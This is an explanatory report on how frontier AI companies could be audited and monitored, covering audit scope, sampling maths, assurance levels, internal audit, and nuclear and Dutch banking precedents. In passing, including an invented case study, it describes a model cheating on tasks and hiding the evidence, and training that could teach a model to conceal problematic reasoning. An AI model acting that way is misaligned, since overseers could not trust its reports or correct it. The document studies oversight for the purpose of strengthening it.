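Before an auditor can pick alerts from a company's log and trace what happened, the auditor and the company have to agree on what the auditor may see and what would count as a failure. Afterwards, somebody has to act on the findings. AI companies have little experience of any of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' governance as a whole, or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Proposals for such audits so far borrow heavily from accounting, banking and computer security for this reason.

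### Agreeing on scope, criteria and access

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. For a first audit of governance, the scope might be every decision in the past year to start, pause or release one of the company's most capable models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to report whatever they left out and why, for example because the company refused access. They also want auditors to be free to change the scope as they learn more, since an auditor who came to study releases may discover that the riskiest decisions happen during training.

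An auditor compares the company's conduct with a set of criteria. These can come from the law, the company's own safety framework, industry practice or outside experts, but Brundage and colleagues report that no accepted and detailed set exists for frontier AI. A criterion as vague as "effective escalation of risks" would let an auditor reach almost any conclusion. A more useful one would be that, within 24 hours of the first report, every severe warning reaches someone who can pause the training run. If the company's framework is too vague to yield a criterion like this, the auditor can report that as a finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing down the questions and the standard for success before seeing the evidence, as scientists do when they register a study in advance.

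Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor may need into four kinds. Structural information includes organisation charts and board minutes, and procedural information covers written instructions and the design of safeguards. With these alone, an auditor can judge whether a procedure makes sense but not whether anyone follows it. To check that, the auditor needs operational information, such as interviews, incident records and internal messages. Companies guard this more closely because it can reveal how staff get round the rules. Technical information, such as system logs and model weights, is the most dangerous to leak. An audit of governance can mostly do without it, so the main security argument for keeping outsiders away applies least to this kind of audit.

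Companies can protect sensitive documents by having auditors read them on site, on monitored devices, and by showing some documents to only part of the audit team. Engineers have developed a more elaborate method for testing models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested a Google model inside a sealed computing environment. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test questions. This method does not protect interviews or meeting notes, so auditors will still depend on contracts and trust for those.

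The contract also has to cover what happens if the company withdraws from the audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies could withdraw without public notice until they had approved the use of their confidential information. An audit of management on those terms would mislead readers, because the companies with the worst findings would have the most reason to withdraw. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can.

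### Finding out what happened

The auditor first reads the firm's charters, policies and minutes to map who has the authority to make which decisions. Some problems show up at this stage, such as a committee that reviews releases but has no power to stop one, or a risk assessment signed the day after the launch.

The auditor should use interviews to check whether the firm's written rules about who can make decisions work in practice. They should speak separately to people in safety, security, policy and product teams, without their managers present, and ask some of the same questions, such as "Who could have stopped the last training run, and how would you have reached them?" If a researcher names the safety committee, an engineer names the head of research, and the head of research thinks only the chief executive could have done it, the written rule isn't working.

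Next the auditor traces some real decisions from start to finish. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders do this for whole training runs. As MINT Research describes the proposal, reviewers would examine every change the developer made during the run, such as adding data or cleaning up the model's written reasoning, and check what staff had seen and how they responded. A developer who keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning could end up with a model that merely hides the problem. An auditor who examined one decision at a time would miss this, because each change might be reasonable on its own.

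Finally, the auditor tests whether important procedures work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies when hackers broke in through weaknesses it knew about and had not patched. An auditor who only read the policies might have been satisfied, but picking known weaknesses from the register and checking the servers would have revealed the missing patches.

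The number of cases an auditor should check depends on how rare the failures are. If a procedure fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 25 cases, an auditor has a 93% chance of catching a procedure that fails one time in ten, but only a 40% chance if it fails one time in fifty. A 95% chance of catching the rarer failure would take about 149 cases. An AI company may make only a few dozen major decisions a year, so the auditor can read them all. For procedures that staff rarely use, a drill is better. With the agreement of one or two senior people, the auditor could send a realistic false warning on a Saturday night and time the response.

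The company then sees a draft of the findings so it can correct errors and add evidence. Brundage and colleagues would include the company's objections and the auditor's answers in the final record. Unresolved disputes would go to arbitration so that they don't delay the report. Later the auditor returns to test the fixes, because a memo stating that the work is complete is not enough, as BP's recurring audit findings showed.

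### Evidence to request and signs of trouble

Manheim and colleagues would expect a company with a healthy safety culture to give staff protection and incentives for reporting failures, and a way to raise concerns. The company would keep a risk register, a list of known risks and what it is doing about each, and have working safeguards against those risks. It would have a clear procedure for stopping development or training when someone raises a concern. Auditors would look at how staff had used each of these systems and at any exercises that tested them.

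Most of the list concerns governance and management, which are better documented than culture. The table restates the list as requests an auditor could make and adds some others.

| | Evidence to request | Bad signs |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Rules on who can pause training or block a release; board minutes; every case in which executives overruled safety advisers | Staff disagree about who can stop a run; directors learn of disputes after the release |
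| Management | The risk register, with a named person and deadline for each risk; the log of faults; results of drills | Deadlines that keep moving; the same fault returning after someone marked it as fixed |
| Culture | Concerns that staff raised and what followed; interviews with current and former staff; an anonymous survey | People who raised concerns lost responsibilities or left; staff discuss risks in private chats but not in the official channel |

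An auditor can test a risk register by picking an entry and asking to see the safeguard working. The auditor can also pick a recent incident and check whether the register listed that risk the day before. If the safeguards work but the risks behind recent incidents are missing, the register probably covers the risks that are easiest to manage.

Auditors need to make a similar check on the channel for raising concerns, to see what happens to a report as it moves up the firm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must send directors and officers quarterly summaries of what staff disclose through an anonymous process. An auditor could compare these summaries with the original reports to see what the directors were not told.

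The power to stop training is harder to judge, because a company may go years without needing it. Manheim and colleagues point to crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-ranking decision-makers more power to veto. If nobody at an AI company has ever paused a training run, the auditor can ask who came closest and why they didn't.

Manheim and colleagues also argue that a responsible company will have caught and recorded some safety failures before any auditor arrives, so having no such records is a warning sign. The warning is more serious the more chances the company has had to catch something. In the earlier invented example, 20% of models have a serious fault and the company's tests catch 80% of those, so it catches a fault in 16% of its models. An honest company would then have a 17% chance of catching nothing in its first ten models, but only a 3% chance in its first twenty. An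 empty log therefore proves little about a young company but is very suspicious when it should cover two years of alerts, near misses and test failures.

Once companies know that auditors distrust an empty log, they can fill it with trivial problems. A better test is whether the log contains a problem that was damaging to the company to admit, such as a fault that delayed a launch.

### How much an audit can rule out

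The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much they reveal about the organisation as well as its models.

| Assurance | Duration | What auditors see of the organisation | What they can detect | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (level 1) | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, a few key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any concealment |
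| Moderate (level 2) | Months at least | Decision records, warnings passed upwards, past incidents, staff in several functions | Carelessness; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| High (level 3) | Several years | Any decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception |
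| Very high (level 4) | Continuous | Everything, through several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

An audit at the moderate level of assurance can confirm from records that, for example, the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. But only an audit at the high level includes a full assessment of safety culture. An audit might therefore meet the near-term goal Brundage and colleagues set for the leading developers and still fall short of what Manheim and colleagues call sufficient.

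Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited-assurance audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate-assurance one $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest assurance levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the demands on senior staff's time and the risk of leaks are probably bigger obstacles than the fee.

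In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported early pilots at the limited level and expected moderate assurance to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought high assurance might follow in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year, if companies and funders invested heavily. The closest published attempt is METR's assessment of four companies. It went beyond limited assurance in some ways by covering internal use of AI, but it looked at only one month and was not meant to trace management decisions. METR assigned it no assurance level and acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. AVERI's trial with Google only tested a model. Neither project shows that anyone has yet audited an AI company's governance at the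 moderate level.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

An internal audit unit can watch a company all year, unlike outside auditors, who are there only for a time. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the unit's role using the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use and which is especially popular in finance. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as risk and security form the second line and advise and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line, which stays out of daily operations and reports to the board.

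In the earlier example, a model will help a user break into a hospital's network if asked in Portuguese. The product team would have to fix the fault, and the risk team would ask which other languages nobody had tested. Internal auditors would ask why the risk team had not raised that question before, and would tell the board whether the risk team's checks could be trusted to catch the next fault of this kind.

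Boards need this because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that report is. Schuett cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether an internal audit unit would have changed the outcome. Internal auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers, who might trust an auditor more than a manager and could speak to one without disclosing secrets outside the company.

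Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies don't prove that the auditors caused the improvement, because well-run firms may be more likely to have good internal auditors. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit unit. Of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, only G42's mentioned independent internal audits. Those audits would check whether staff complied with the framework, but not necessarily whether the framework kept risks under control.

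A company that wants an internal audit unit has to decide what the unit will examine, who will staff it, how often it will conduct audits and what it may have access to. Gomez and colleagues compare the options. Audits of models give the most direct view of danger but go out of date fastest. Audits of governance cost less and stay valid for longer, but on their own they would have missed Equifax's unpatched servers. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly reviews as a baseline for high-risk areas, with quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

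When an AI company chooses its auditors, it has to consider secrecy as well as the usual trade-off between insiders' knowledge and outsiders' credibility. Employees can read confidential files without data leaving the company. An outside firm can start quickly, but using one means sending the most data outside, and the firm may also be selling the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in specialists. The specialists can sometimes work from answers that the internal auditors have verified, without seeing the most sensitive files. The arrangement can also change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

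Schuett expects internal auditors to slow some decisions and warns that senior managers may find informal ways to control them. Few people know both auditing and AI. Manheim and colleagues think internal audits without outside input can easily become "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer than it is. Auditors the company controls may also become part of product development, finding faults for engineers to patch until the model passes, while the public never learns that it failed. Brundage and colleagues agree that internal audit alone is not independent enough.

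Schuett and Gomez and colleagues can accept all of this, because they want internal audit to work alongside outside checks. BP's history also suggests that auditors' lack of independence is only part of the problem, since BP's internal auditors warned the company clearly and it did too little. Manheim and colleagues are right that the public should not rely on audits it cannot see, but a board that is willing to act could learn a great deal from its own auditors.

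### From a finding to a goal

Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and executives get the full report, that other employees be able to read a lightly edited version, and that the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. In Illinois, the lead auditor will have to sign the report, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. National Law Review said the full report would go to state officials, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy. If DLA Piper is right, the directors may be the only people who have power over the company's executives and are sure to see the full report.

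Manheim and colleagues want audits to inform a company's strategic goals, but they do not explain how. An invented case can show the steps.

An auditor examines a company's last large training run, which took twelve weeks. In the fourth week, the team testing the model noticed it cheating on tasks and hiding the evidence. By the end of the run, the team had logged 20 warnings it rated severe. Only the head of research and two deputies could pause the run. The auditor traces each warning and finds that 6 reached one of these three within 24 hours, 5 reached them later and 9 never reached them.

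Auditors learn the reasons by interviewing staff. The testers thought that posting a warning in a shared channel counted as reporting it. The deputies had muted the channel because it also carried hundreds of automatic messages a day. Two testers had thought of telephoning, but a pause would have cost about $1 million a day and they did not want to be wrong. The first two problems are faults in the management system, and the third is partly cultural.

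In the draft finding, the auditor states that 9 of 20 severe warnings never reached anyone who could pause the run, and that the company's framework calls for "prompt" escalation without naming a recipient or a deadline. The auditor bases this on the log, the messages and the interviews. The auditor concludes only that the run continued for eight weeks after the first warning without an informed decision to continue it, and does not claim that the model was dangerous or that a pause would have been right.

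The head of research replies that three of the lost warnings repeated others that had arrived. The auditor checks, agrees about two of them, and changes the finding to 7 of 18. The share that arrived on time is now 6 of 18, or 33%.

The board could respond by asking for "better communication", which nobody could check. Instead it makes three decisions:

- **A goal.** In the next large run, at least 95% of severe warnings must reach someone who can pause it within 24 hours.
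- **A budget.** The company will pay for an on-call rota and set aside the cost of five days' pause, so that a tester who raises the alarm does not have to justify the expense.
- **A condition.** The next large run cannot start until staff have passed two unannounced drills, and the resulting model cannot go on sale until internal auditors have reported on the warnings from the run.

The board also moves the planned launch back by two weeks. If the schedule had no room for a pause, few people with the power to order one would use it. A board might reasonably decide that these changes are too burdensome. It should then record who accepted the risk and why, so that the next auditor can check whether the reasons still hold.

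The head of research is responsible for meeting the goal but does not judge whether the company has met it. The risk team follows the figures during the run, internal auditors conduct the drills and check a sample of warnings, and a board committee decides when to close the finding. An external auditor repeats some of the checks the following year.

After the next run, the research department reports that all 10 severe warnings arrived on time. The internal auditors also read the warnings that testers had rated moderate and conclude that 8 of them were severe. Only one of those 8 arrived within a day. The true figure is 11 of 18, or 61%, which is much better than before but far below the goal. Testers may have lowered their ratings to avoid trouble, or they may have honestly disagreed with the auditors. Either way, a board that relied on the department's figure would have believed the problem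 was gone.

The committee keeps the finding open and holds back the release while the head of research reviews the seven warnings that came late or not at all. It also has a second team rate future warnings without seeing the testers' ratings. In the next run, 19 of 20 severe warnings arrive on time by the second team's count. The internal auditors confirm the figure, and the committee closes the finding.

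### When auditors judge their own advice

If the auditor in this example had also designed the on-call rota, they would have to test their own design a year later, and reporting that it had failed would mean admitting to bad advice. They could be tempted to choose an easy drill, or to blame the staff for using the rota badly.

Auditing and advising are hard to separate. Under the Three Lines Model, internal auditors give the board both assurance and advice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to recommend remedies in their reports but also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. Gomez and colleagues warn that internal auditors lose independence if they check controls they recently helped to design, unless enough time has passed. Manheim and colleagues would prefer companies to find most improvements themselves and auditors to check that the companies have a working process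 for doing so.

Banning advice would waste what auditors learn. An auditor who has seen four companies lose warnings in crowded channels probably knows which remedies worked. A sensible compromise is for auditors to specify the result they want, such as a warning arriving within a day, and describe what has worked elsewhere, while managers choose and build the remedy. Someone who gave no advice on the remedy should then test it. Because few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, the tester may have to come from the same audit firm. In that case, the report should disclose what the firm recommended, so that readers know when the firm is judging its own advice.

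## How safety culture could be monitored over time

An audit describes a company at a single point in time. A company that promptly passes on severe warnings this year could double its staff or replace its head of research before the auditors return. Nuclear regulators and the Dutch central bank have long tried to track changes in the culture of the firms they supervise, and auditors of AI companies could borrow many of their methods, though it is less clear how much good those methods have done.

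### How nuclear regulators build up a picture

The IAEA's 2013 guidance advises nuclear regulators to build a picture of how a plant's managers and staff treat safety, and to keep correcting it. It warns them against declaring the plant's safety culture good or bad. It also describes six sources they can draw on and rates them for accuracy and effort.

| Source | Accuracy of the picture | Effort for the regulator |
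|---|---|---|
| The plant's assessment of its own culture | Medium | Low |
| An assessment by an independent organisation | Medium | Low |
| Meetings with senior managers | Limited | Medium |
| A special on-site review of culture | Realistic (the top rating) | High |
| Inspections of the management system | Medium; less if they cover only formalities | Low |
| Signs of culture that inspectors notice on ordinary visits | Medium, if someone analyses the trends | Medium, after an intensive start |

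These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. The IAEA recommends combining several sources, because ordinary visits cover a long period in little depth, while a special review is thorough but covers only one point in time.

The regulator first trains its staff and agrees with the plant's managers on what safety culture means. Inspectors then read documents, watch people work, interview staff, study past incidents and sometimes use questionnaires. A team that includes engineers and specialists in human behaviour sorts the facts, looks for patterns and sends inspectors back to collect missing information. Senior regulators discuss the findings with the plant's managers, who decide what to improve, and inspectors check the effects in the next round.

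In an invented example from the guidance, an inspector watching a training session hears trainees complain that they have no printed materials, and the trainer explains that the printer is broken. The regulator then reads that the plant has cut its training budget by 20%. The director produces minutes showing that managers considered the effects and that only logistics suffered. But operators who made errors in two recent incidents were overdue for refresher training in radiation protection, although this did not directly cause the incidents. Training staff say in interviews that they are overloaded, partly because of new quality procedures and because two colleagues retired and were not replaced. Finally, someone rereads the regulator's previous annual report. The plant had introduced the quality procedures in response to that report's criticism of the quality of its training.

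No single fact here would justify action. Together they suggest that managers answered a complaint about training by giving the trainers more paperwork.

Inspectors who collect hundreds of facts about a large plant can probably link six of them into a story of decline even if the plant isn't declining. The IAEA tells inspectors to look for strong performance as well as weak, and to investigate further when facts conflict. Auditors could add a stricter check by writing down what else should be true if the story is right. In the example, refresher training should be running late across the plant, not just for the operators who made mistakes.

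Small observations can be revealing. *Safety Culture Oversight* describes an inspector in a nuclear control room who saw an operator clear an alarm without checking the card that explained it. The operator blamed maintenance work but could not explain the connection, and the inspector found none. An observer at an AI company could similarly watch how on-call staff handle alerts.

The IAEA developed its approach partly through projects with the Bulgarian and Romanian regulators. Its guidance does not report whether any plant became safer as a result.

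### Inside the boardrooms of Dutch banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), decided that checking firms' figures was not enough. It recruited organisational psychologists and around 2010 began examining how the leaders of banks, insurers and pension funds behave. DNB's 2015 book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* divides these examinations into four phases.

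The examiners start with documents, such as organisation charts, staff surveys and codes of conduct. They choose a question, such as why a board fails to carry out its plans. They also choose one major decision to study, such as a merger or a new product. Then they meet the firm's managers to explain what they are doing. Taking part is compulsory, but people will not say much to examiners they distrust.

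In the second phase, each board member completes a self-assessment. Some have instead referred the examiners to their CVs or written that they did not understand the questions. The examiners then interview the members, asking what each person did about the chosen decision, what the others did, and why. At one firm, board members kept using the word "respect". The examiners asked every member what it meant and concluded that the board was still too polite for plain criticism, which they recorded as a risk. In this phase, the examiners also watch a board meeting and survey employees throughout the firm.

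*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how the examiners then test their conclusions. Colleagues who were not involved in the examination and staff from another Dutch regulator challenge these conclusions. The examiners revise their assessment and face a second challenge. Finally, they discuss the results with the firm's leaders, sometimes in painful detail, and monitor what changes. If a board refuses to recognise a serious problem, DNB becomes more directive and expects action quickly.

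At an AI company, examiners could study the decision to release a particular model. They could separately ask each person involved when they first thought the release might have to wait and whom they told.

### What evaluations of the Dutch programme found

After more than 50 examinations, DNB reported that over half of the boards it had assessed had serious cultural problems, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged. DNB tended to choose firms that it was worried about or that mattered most to the economy, so the figure does not describe Dutch finance as a whole. In some cases, its work led to board members being dismissed.

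A consultancy that evaluated the programme spoke to board members of nine firms, as well as experts and officials. The interviewees praised the examiners' professionalism and called the method original and effective. However, DNB's summary of the evaluation contains no measurements of whether the firms later took fewer dangerous risks, just opinions.

Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, executives and outside advisers, and concluded that the programme's tangible effect was unproven, though they had not set out to measure it. Their sample was not random, and several bankers refused to take part, perhaps because their examinations had gone badly.

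The executives disagreed about whether examiners see a board's normal behaviour. One said that directors resolved to behave well but forgot the visitors within five minutes. Another had told colleagues during an observed meeting that they were "acting weird", and said that his board settled disagreements before meetings in case DNB misread them. An adviser had heard of boards postponing sensitive subjects until the examiners had left. Other complaints were that examiners paid too little attention to anyone below the board and were too young for senior bankers to take seriously.

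DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews the central bank's examinations of 19 banks since 2015. Where DNB had examined a bank several times, leaders had become more aware of their persistent habits and were deliberately trying to change them. Many problems remained. At half of the banks, senior managers still went straight for quick fixes and didn't regularly take time to reflect. DNB had no comparison group of unexamined banks, and it acknowledges that pressure from society also made banks pay more attention to culture.

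About half of the banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and DNB saw critical discussion even less often at those banks than at the others. If AI companies are similar, the most reassuring self-assessments could come from companies where few people dare to disagree.

DNB also found a bank whose leaders said that risk management was a priority but paid attention only to commercial successes. Staff who turned down business because it was too risky got no recognition, and employees concluded that commercial success mattered more. An auditor at an AI company could check for the same problem by finding out what happened to the last person who delayed a launch.

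Wijnand Nuijts, who led the Dutch programme, has said it is not a panacea, according to FINSIA, a professional body for finance in Australia and New Zealand. His team of 13 had carried out about 100 assessments in eight years, or roughly one per person per year. There are far fewer leading AI developers than Dutch financial firms, so a team of that size could probably examine each developer every year.

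### Overseeing a firm without managing it

A supervisor who criticises how a board discusses risk comes close to telling it how to run the company. The NRC made this objection after Davis-Besse, and the IAEA largely shares it. The IAEA wants regulators to set general requirements, such as encouraging staff to question things, without prescribing how to meet them. A regulator that controlled the details could weaken a plant's efforts to regulate itself and make it less clear who was responsible for safety.

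DNB takes a similar position. Firms often ask it to describe the culture it wants, and it declines because it does not want to "sit in the driver's seat". Some of the people Conley and colleagues interviewed thought that DNB did have a preferred culture, with open debate and no dominant chief executive, but avoided admitting it because no law gave it the right to impose one. One adviser worried that bankers would stop thinking about their own culture and wait for the central bank to tell them what to do.

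DNB also decides, in a separate process, whether people are fit to sit on a board. Its staff said that the culture examinations have no direct connection with these decisions. Many bankers assumed there was one, and a lawyer who had advised boards thought that much less would have changed if people had not feared being judged unfit. Such pressure may be effective, but it is unfair if people can lose their jobs over unwritten standards.

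Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is wary of concentrating too much on culture. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he argues that behaviour is what ultimately matters, and that governance affects it. This suggests that a government could penalise specific conduct at AI companies, such as punishing someone who reported a fault or hiding a severe warning from the board, but require companies to monitor their culture without penalising a poor score. Managers would still choose the remedies and would have less reason to manipulate the survey, though they might ignore it if a poor score carried no penalty.

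### A timetable for an AI company

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, carry out extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. They also want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding that testers can reach someone with the power to pause a training run might depend on an on-call rota. If the company abolished the rota, the finding would lapse that day, even if the next review was ten months away.

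A deep review once a year seems reasonable for a company that is growing quickly. Reviewers could follow one or two major decisions, as DNB does, but spend more of their time with middle managers and engineers. They could choose at short notice which meetings to watch, and read the messages participants exchanged beforehand to see whether the real argument had taken place elsewhere. Asking some of the same questions every year would make those answers comparable.

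The company and its reviewers should agree in advance on what triggers an extra review, or managers will be tempted to decide that an embarrassing incident does not qualify. The list could include any severe incident, a merger, a new head of research, the break-up of a safety team, and the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a concern. It should also include any unexplained event serious enough to make staff shut down a shared system, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026 without recognising what the company's agents were doing.

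The IAEA warns that evidence collected during a reorganisation can be chaotic. Staff may not know who their manager is or whether they trust that manager. Reviewers could check within days who now has the authority to stop a run, then return a few months later to ask whether staff feel able to use it.

### Four leading indicators

Between reviews, the board could watch a few leading indicators, which are measures meant to worsen before accidents happen. Internal auditors, or others who don't answer to the managers concerned, should collect them. Each indicator can mislead even if everyone is honest, and each can be manipulated.

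One measure is how long the company takes to close reported problems. A lengthening delay may mean that staff are overloaded or that managers have stopped caring. But an average that covers only closed problems leaves out those still open. If staff receive ten reports, close eight in 5 days each and leave the two hardest open, the average is 5 days. If they then fix those two after 90 days, the average rises to 22 days, so the company looks worse for having dealt with its hardest problems. The share of severe problems still open after 30 days is a better measure. Staff could manipulate that too, by closing reports without fixing anything or by lowering their severity ratings, so someone independent should retest a sample of closed problems and check a sample of the ratings.

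One measure of safety culture is the number of exceptions a company grants to its safety rules. A rise may show that the company is putting deadlines ahead of safety, but it may also show that staff have begun to ask permission for things they used to do quietly. The count should also be compared with the number of launches. If a company grants six exceptions for twelve launches one year and four for four launches the next, the total falls but the rate doubles. The easiest way to cheat on this measure is to loosen the rules until nobody needs an exception, so the board should see every rule change alongside the count.

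Repeated exceptions to the same rule deserve attention. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the space shuttle Challenger described how an organisation comes to accept a fault as normal when nothing terrible follows. They also describe how large internet companies limit exceptions to their reliability rules. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and staff delay new features once a service exceeds the limit. Leaders can often overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An AI company could do the same for safety rules, although companies lose customers when a service goes down and may lose nothing when they skip a safety test.

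An increase in reports of safety concerns can mean more danger or more trust, as with the chemical company's "learning events". A survey of how many employees had a serious concern and how many reported it can help to separate the two. If 50 employees had one last year and 20 reported it, 40% spoke up. If 40 had one this year and 30 reported it, 75% spoke up, and reports rose by half even though fewer employees had concerns.

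Managers could inflate the number of reported concerns by encouraging trivial ones, or reduce it by asking people to discuss concerns before writing them down. They could also mark a concern as resolved when the person who raised it disagrees. Someone outside the management line should therefore contact that person six months later, ask whether they would raise a concern again, and compare their pay and duties with those of similar colleagues.

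Departures of safety staff can be a warning sign, because leading AI experts can choose their employers and, as Kroll and colleagues note, do move when they think a firm is not serious about safety. But they may also leave for more money or to start a company, and safety teams are small enough for departures to vary a lot by chance. In a team of 40 where each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a year, six departures are normal, and ten or more would happen by chance in about one year in 15 if people decide independently. A company could also hide losses by moving safety researchers to product teams, which isn't counted as a departure, or by giving product engineers safety titles. The board should see transfers and dismissals as well as resignations, compare them with turnover in other research teams, and have an outsider conduct the exit interviews.

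Combining the four measures into a single score could let fast repairs offset a hundred exceptions. DNB tried a metric in an early pilot and dropped it. Its staff told Conley and colleagues that assessing culture requires judgement, though one banker thought that frequent, consistent surveys could predict problems.

Linking the indicators to bonuses is also risky, as BP's reliance on its injury rate showed. An AI company could instead reward work that an independent checker has confirmed, such as a repair that passed a retest, and avoid basing anyone's pay on the number of concerns raised.

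### When a survey score changes

A company will probably also survey its staff between deep reviews. These surveys can show directly whether people believe they may stop dangerous work, even if they turn out not to predict accidents. If agreement with the statement "I could halt a run without harm to my career" fell from 70% to 62% in a year, whether the board should worry would depend partly on how many people answered.

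If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who agree in the two surveys, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents, the 95% interval for the fall is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

This assumes each survey reached a separate random sample from a much larger workforce. With 200 respondents each time, the interval for the fall runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the answers are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a large fall. With 600 each time, the interval is about 3 to 13 points, which is good evidence of a real fall.

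Asking the same people twice can be as informative as tripling the sample. Say 200 people answer both surveys, 22 of them switch from agreeing to disagreeing, and 6 switch the other way. Agreement again falls from 70% to 62%, but the interval for the fall is about 3 to 13 points, because most people's answers did not change. Someone has to link each person's answers across the two years, which may frighten the people whose honesty matters most. An outside survey firm could hold the codes that link the answers and report results only for large groups.

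If nearly everyone in the company answers, there is little sampling error, so an 8-point fall reflects a real change in the answers and the board needs to find out why. With a smaller sample, the board should not dismiss the fall just because the interval includes zero, since a real fall of 8 points would be serious and a few interviews take little effort. The board should also choose the questions it cares about most before the survey. If it searches 20 questions for a bad result afterwards, on average one will appear to have changed even if nothing has. It should compare each result with the first year's as well as the previous year's, or it could miss a slow decline of two points a year.

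Departures can distort survey results more than sampling error does. In a team of 100, for example, 60 people agree with a survey statement about halting a run and 40 disagree. Then 20 of those who disagree resign, and the company replaces them with 20 recruits, 18 of whom agree because they have not yet seen anyone try to halt a run. If no one else changes their answer, agreement rises from 60% to 78%.

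| | Agree | Disagree | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignations | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 20 people resign | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| After 20 recruits join | 78 | 22 | 78% |

Agreement has risen by 18 points although nobody changed their mind. The company may even be in more danger, since half of the people who saw a problem have left, yet a chart of the yearly averages would show an improvement.

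Linking each person's answers across the two surveys would show that none of the 20 people who left had agreed. Of the 80 who stayed, 60 agreed both times, so their views did not change. The survey firm should report results separately for people who stayed, left and joined, alongside the overall figure.

If the 20 unhappy people stay but stop answering, agreement among the 80 who respond is again 75%. A drop in the response rate from 100% to 80% could therefore be a worse sign than a drop in the score, particularly if the missing answers come from one department.

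### Why an AI company cannot simply install a safety culture

A company could adopt all of these measures and still have a poor safety culture. The sociologist Susan Silbey warns that engineers cannot install a culture the way they install an operating system. Kroll and colleagues describe culture as the product of an organisation's history and of who holds power in it. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but it does not ensure that people take them. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a senior one, but that will last only if the airline has decided to accept a delayed flight.

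If an AI company required somebody to argue against every launch, an auditor could easily confirm that somebody did, but this might reveal little about the company's safety culture. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a designated devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was not sincere. An auditor would learn more by looking for a launch that changed because of an objection.

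David Manheim, who led the paper proposing that audits cover a firm's culture, has separately explained why safety culture will be hard to build in AI. People in the field do not agree on what the risks are. Pilots may die in a crash they cause, whereas most harm from AI falls on other people or lies in the future, so developers get few reminders to be careful. Other industries maintain their safety cultures with checklists and drills for familiar dangers, but many AI risks don't suit such routines.

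Manheim also traces the industry's habits to universities, which value openness and where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and to start-ups, which value speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and AI companies have not been hiring people who care about safety culture. Manheim contrasts these companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where a safety problem stops everything.

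That contrast makes the older industries look better than they are, as Davis-Besse and Boeing show. Manheim's 2023 point about routines has also become somewhat weaker. AI agents now misbehave often enough in testing to give staff regular practice, and OpenAI's rule about pausing within 30 minutes of a severe alert is the kind of routine a company can drill. But the engineers who practise it are still seldom the people who would be hurt if they failed.

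Monitoring can work even when people disagree about the risks, as long as it focuses on conduct. An engineer who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who finds the idea absurd can both accept that a severe warning should reach someone with authority within a day, and both can notice when this stops happening.

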